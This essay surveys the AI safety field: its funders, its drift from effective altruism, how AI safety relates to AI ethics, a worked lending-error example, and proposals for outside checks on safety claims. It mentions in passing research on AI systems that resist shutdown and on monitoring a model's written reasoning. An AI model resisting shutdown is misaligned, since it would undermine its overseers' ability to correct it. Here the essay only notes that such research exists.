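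In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff now argue more specifically that most useful activities may still have no significant project behind them, such as policy work in countries that funders have overlooked. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they say the scarce resource is people who can find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

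A well-funded field could plausibly leave important jobs undone. One commenter on the post doubted that staff were the only obstacle, and named five established groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that could absorb another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that some groups want money from other donors, and that others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

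The funder decides which work still needs doing. Its staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start the organisation. Project Tailwind, a call for founders that it opened in September, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so staff would probably never see a plan to audit mortgage software.

Other donors offer less of an alternative than their number suggests. In 2026, Moskovitz became the second donor to the main round of Tallinn's fund, and he is supplying $29 million of the $63 million.

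Coefficient Giving has broadened its interests a little. It is offering $10 million to $30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is 1% to 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

### Has the field outgrown the movement?

Most AI safety work no longer resembles what Bostrom and Yudkowsky did in the 2000s. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong in July 2026, sorts events in the field's past by type. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but 6% from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Anthropic has more connections in the data than any other organisation, so some of the influence donors once had may have passed to a company.

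Many people in the field have also stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Matt Reardon, one of the two NEST presidents who answered The Harvard Salient's questions, described this in a 2025 essay, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. He illustrates it with a fictionalised retreat of about 25 people, run by a former EA group under a neutral name. Only three or four of them were vegetarian or vegan, when he would have expected about 70%. A talk on earning money to give away got polite nods and offended a few people. Almost everything else on the programme was about AI.

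Reardon regrets the change, but critics of the movement will want to know whether it dropped its priorities along with the label. His essay has evidence on both sides. He complains that a summary of AI risks in BlueDot Impact's course covers discrimination, copyright, exploited workers and privacy before what he calls "real risks". He has also met people who finished the course and seemed unaware of existential risk. If he is right, at least one course from this circle is broader than the movement's critics assume.

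But Reardon also portrays the breadth as a tactic. He says organisations take on ordinary questions to win credibility and attract talented staff, and plan to use their influence against extinction risk once there are clearer ways to do so. He writes that making AI less racist "doesn't really cut it" when judged by its effect on the long-run future. His account will confirm some critics' suspicions, but he is one former adviser at 80,000 Hours and can't speak for everyone who runs a safety group.

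The organisations' own records suggest that their founders' concern with AI has lasted and has sometimes replaced all their other concerns. 80,000 Hours built its reputation on helping people compare problems and now concentrates on AI. Forethought, MacAskill's research group, began by asking how best to use scarce resources and funded fellowships for doctoral students from a range of fields. It now studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

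A change of name is also poor evidence that priorities have changed. Coefficient Giving said it changed its name because it had a growing number of donors, and that it wanted to keep betting on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics". The British government narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute when it renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, saying that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

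In a 2026 follow-up, Reardon suggests how a group can keep its founders' priorities without hiring people who share their philosophy. Recruits to a professional field have to accept only one unusual thing, which is its subject. An accountant at a safety group doesn't have to be vegan, pledge a tenth of their salary or have read Singer. This makes hiring much easier, but people can then spend years working on the subject the founders chose without comparing it with any other.

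Reardon worries about the opposite outcome, in which staff pursue respectability for so long that they forget about extinction. Both could happen, in different organisations. Researchers could find out which is more common by following safety groups for several years and comparing their research topics with the share of staff who came from the movement. If that share fell but the topics stayed the same, the claim that the field has outgrown effective altruism would be true of its staff but not its priorities.

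### Does discrimination count as a safety problem?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes studies of biased hiring software as well as studies of machines that resist shutdown.

Many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that they often use a narrower one. In 2016 Amodei and his coauthors described the field's concern as harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of AI systems, which would cover a racist mortgage program. Yet the AI Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing is the danger from powerful, misaligned AI. A 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research "with emphasis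 on long-term and long-tail risks". Sam Bowman, in a guide to the field, used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Reardon's remark about racism is a blunter example of the same habit.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that a good definition of AI safety should explain what existing safety research has in common. Much of that research has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, an experiment on today's models counts as safety research only when its author argues that the lesson will carry over to more powerful ones. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, and only the team that already feared catastrophe would add that argument. The NeurIPS workshop's prizes rewarded authors for adding it.

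Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the definition should help to reduce harm. They compare two fields, one that chooses projects by how much harm of any kind each would prevent and one that considers only catastrophes. The broader field can pick any project the narrower one can, and others besides, so it should do at least as well. Work on catastrophe would keep its priority if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

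The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle what to fund, because donors still have to compare a small chance of extinction with the certain harm of unfair mortgages. A donor who thinks $1 million cuts extinction risk by one in ten million could adopt the broad definition and keep funding the same projects, while one who thinks the money has no effect on extinction would move all of it. Changing the definition would let more people apply for grants, but donors would still have to guess what the money achieves when choosing among them.

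A defender of the narrow definition could also say that specialisation is normal. Fire safety and food safety both prevent harm, for example, but have separate inspectors. But those inspectors examine different things with different tools, whereas safety and ethics researchers often study the same models. That makes the separation Roytburg and Miller found in the coauthor network they studied harder to justify.

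Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that the two groups publish in the same places and that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want safety funders to consider research that isn't presented as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Project Tailwind's filter excludes such research, and Coefficient Giving could remove the filter without settling any philosophical question.

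Even the broad definition leaves out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally about reducing harm. A person who is denied a loan may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake. Under their proposal, governments would consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm, so people a system has treated badly could supply evidence but would have no special right to decide.

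### A problem that both fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, look for problems that safety and ethics researchers could work on together without first agreeing on a definition. They describe how the two sides have attacked or ignored each other, or shared conferences while talking past one another. They recommend "critical bridging", which means cooperating on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements.

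They looked for those problems by comparing 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers include the 383 from their earlier review and almost 1,400 more, largely from organisations such as Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, so the new sample is much closer to what critics mean by AI safety. One of the two researchers labelled each paper from its title and abstract. Both fields study models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, deliberate misuse, and systems that meet data unlike their training data.

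The last of these shows what cooperation could achieve. Suppose a bank tests a lending program on 1,000 applicants, 900 living in cities and 100 in rural areas. The program makes mistakes on 5% of the city applicants and 25% of the rural ones, or 7% overall. The bank then opens in a region where half the applicants are rural.

| Situation | Rural share of applicants | Errors, city | Errors, rural | Errors overall |
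|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 10% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| New region | 50% | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| New region, program declines to score unusual cases | 50% | 5% | No decision | 5% of those scored |

A safety researcher would notice that the error rate had more than doubled when the program was used on a different population, while an ethics researcher would notice that rural applicants suffer five times as many mistakes. Both are describing the same fault, and breaking results down by group, as the ethics researcher habitually does, would have exposed it before the bank opened in the new region. Better data on rural applicants would help with both complaints.

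A common safety technique is to have a system detect unfamiliar cases and decline to handle them. In the bottom row, the program does this with every rural application. Its error rate falls to 5%, which may satisfy the safety researcher, but half the region can no longer get a decision. So the two researchers can still disagree about whether the bank has solved the problem they both saw.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers have methods that the ethics papers lacked, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Each field could adopt the other's methods even if no one changed their mind about the risk of extinction.

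The language of safety papers has already moved closer to that of ethics papers, though this may be because AI writing tools make all papers sound alike. The proposal also avoids the hardest parts of the dispute, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study who funds the research or how to settle conflicts of values. They say that forces such as private funding may be the main cause of the hostility, and they accept that open confrontation may sometimes be better than a compromise that lets companies look responsible.

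### Evidence that outsiders can check

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University published *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a code of research norms addressing the related complaint that safety researchers mostly check one another's work. It starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will never do something. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% matters most when the claim is that a model is safe.

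Navaie checked ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Only one person read the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with such checks could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose researchers ask governments to act on their findings.

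The code has eight principles, and its requirements grow with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea has to label guesses as guesses, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Someone who claims a method reduces catastrophic risk has to let outsiders try to disprove the claim. A company using research to justify releasing a model would normally have to meet all eight.

Researchers would not have to publish dangerous details. A company that says its model can't help anyone build a weapon could publish its test method and overall results, keep the questions secret, and let vetted outsiders repeat the test. A named committee that included outsiders would have to sign any decision to withhold information and say when it would reconsider.

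Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. If the funders in the bulletin reserved that share of their entire $1.8 billion, these teams would get $90 million to $180 million a year, though much of the funders' money doesn't pay for research. This would partly help outsiders who can't afford to check anything, but they would then depend on the same donors as the people they were checking. Navaie would choose some of the claims by lottery, which would stop researchers from submitting only the results they are surest of but wouldn't make the checkers more independent.

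Conferences could enforce the code by refusing papers that don't follow it, and regulators could enforce it by asking for the evidence. Navaie calls it a proposal that still needs testing. The code would make the field's answers more trustworthy, but researchers could follow all eight principles and never study a mortgage program, because the code doesn't cover which questions they choose.

### Safety for whom?

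Sharing the word "safety" can also hide disagreement about what it covers. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea that lets different groups cooperate because each can interpret it in its own way. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) used the word to cover discrimination and called for independent audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used it mainly for mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

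Wang's best example is the US restrictions on computer chip exports. The restrictions are mostly meant to help the United States compete with China, but they also limit who can build the most advanced models, so officials can present them as a safety measure. Wang points out that rising tension with China may increase existential risk as much as reduce it. People on either side of that question can say they support safety, and the choice between confrontation and cooperation gets less discussion than it deserves.

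At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a deepfake is not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with it. Wang thinks the underlying question is whose safety people mean. The lending example shows why this matters, since the bank that stops scoring rural applications has made its program safer for itself. Talk of a risk to all humanity makes the question seem unnecessary.

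A merger of the two fields would also be very unequal. Ethics researchers might get larger grants, but a critic of AI companies could then need approval from Coefficient Giving, which has ties to Anthropic. Some ethics researchers may reasonably prefer a smaller field where they can choose their own questions.

Wang wants a more participatory process, along with stronger employment laws and bans on some uses of AI, but doesn't explain how participants would settle their disagreements. Participation is easiest to organise when a system affects a particular group. Rural borrowers, for example, can describe how being refused a loan affects them. Nobody has that kind of experience of extinction, and it would affect everyone, so the whole public has a right to take part. The public already has legislatures, which can hear from both kinds of researcher and which voters, if they dislike the result,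 can replace, as they can't with a foundation.
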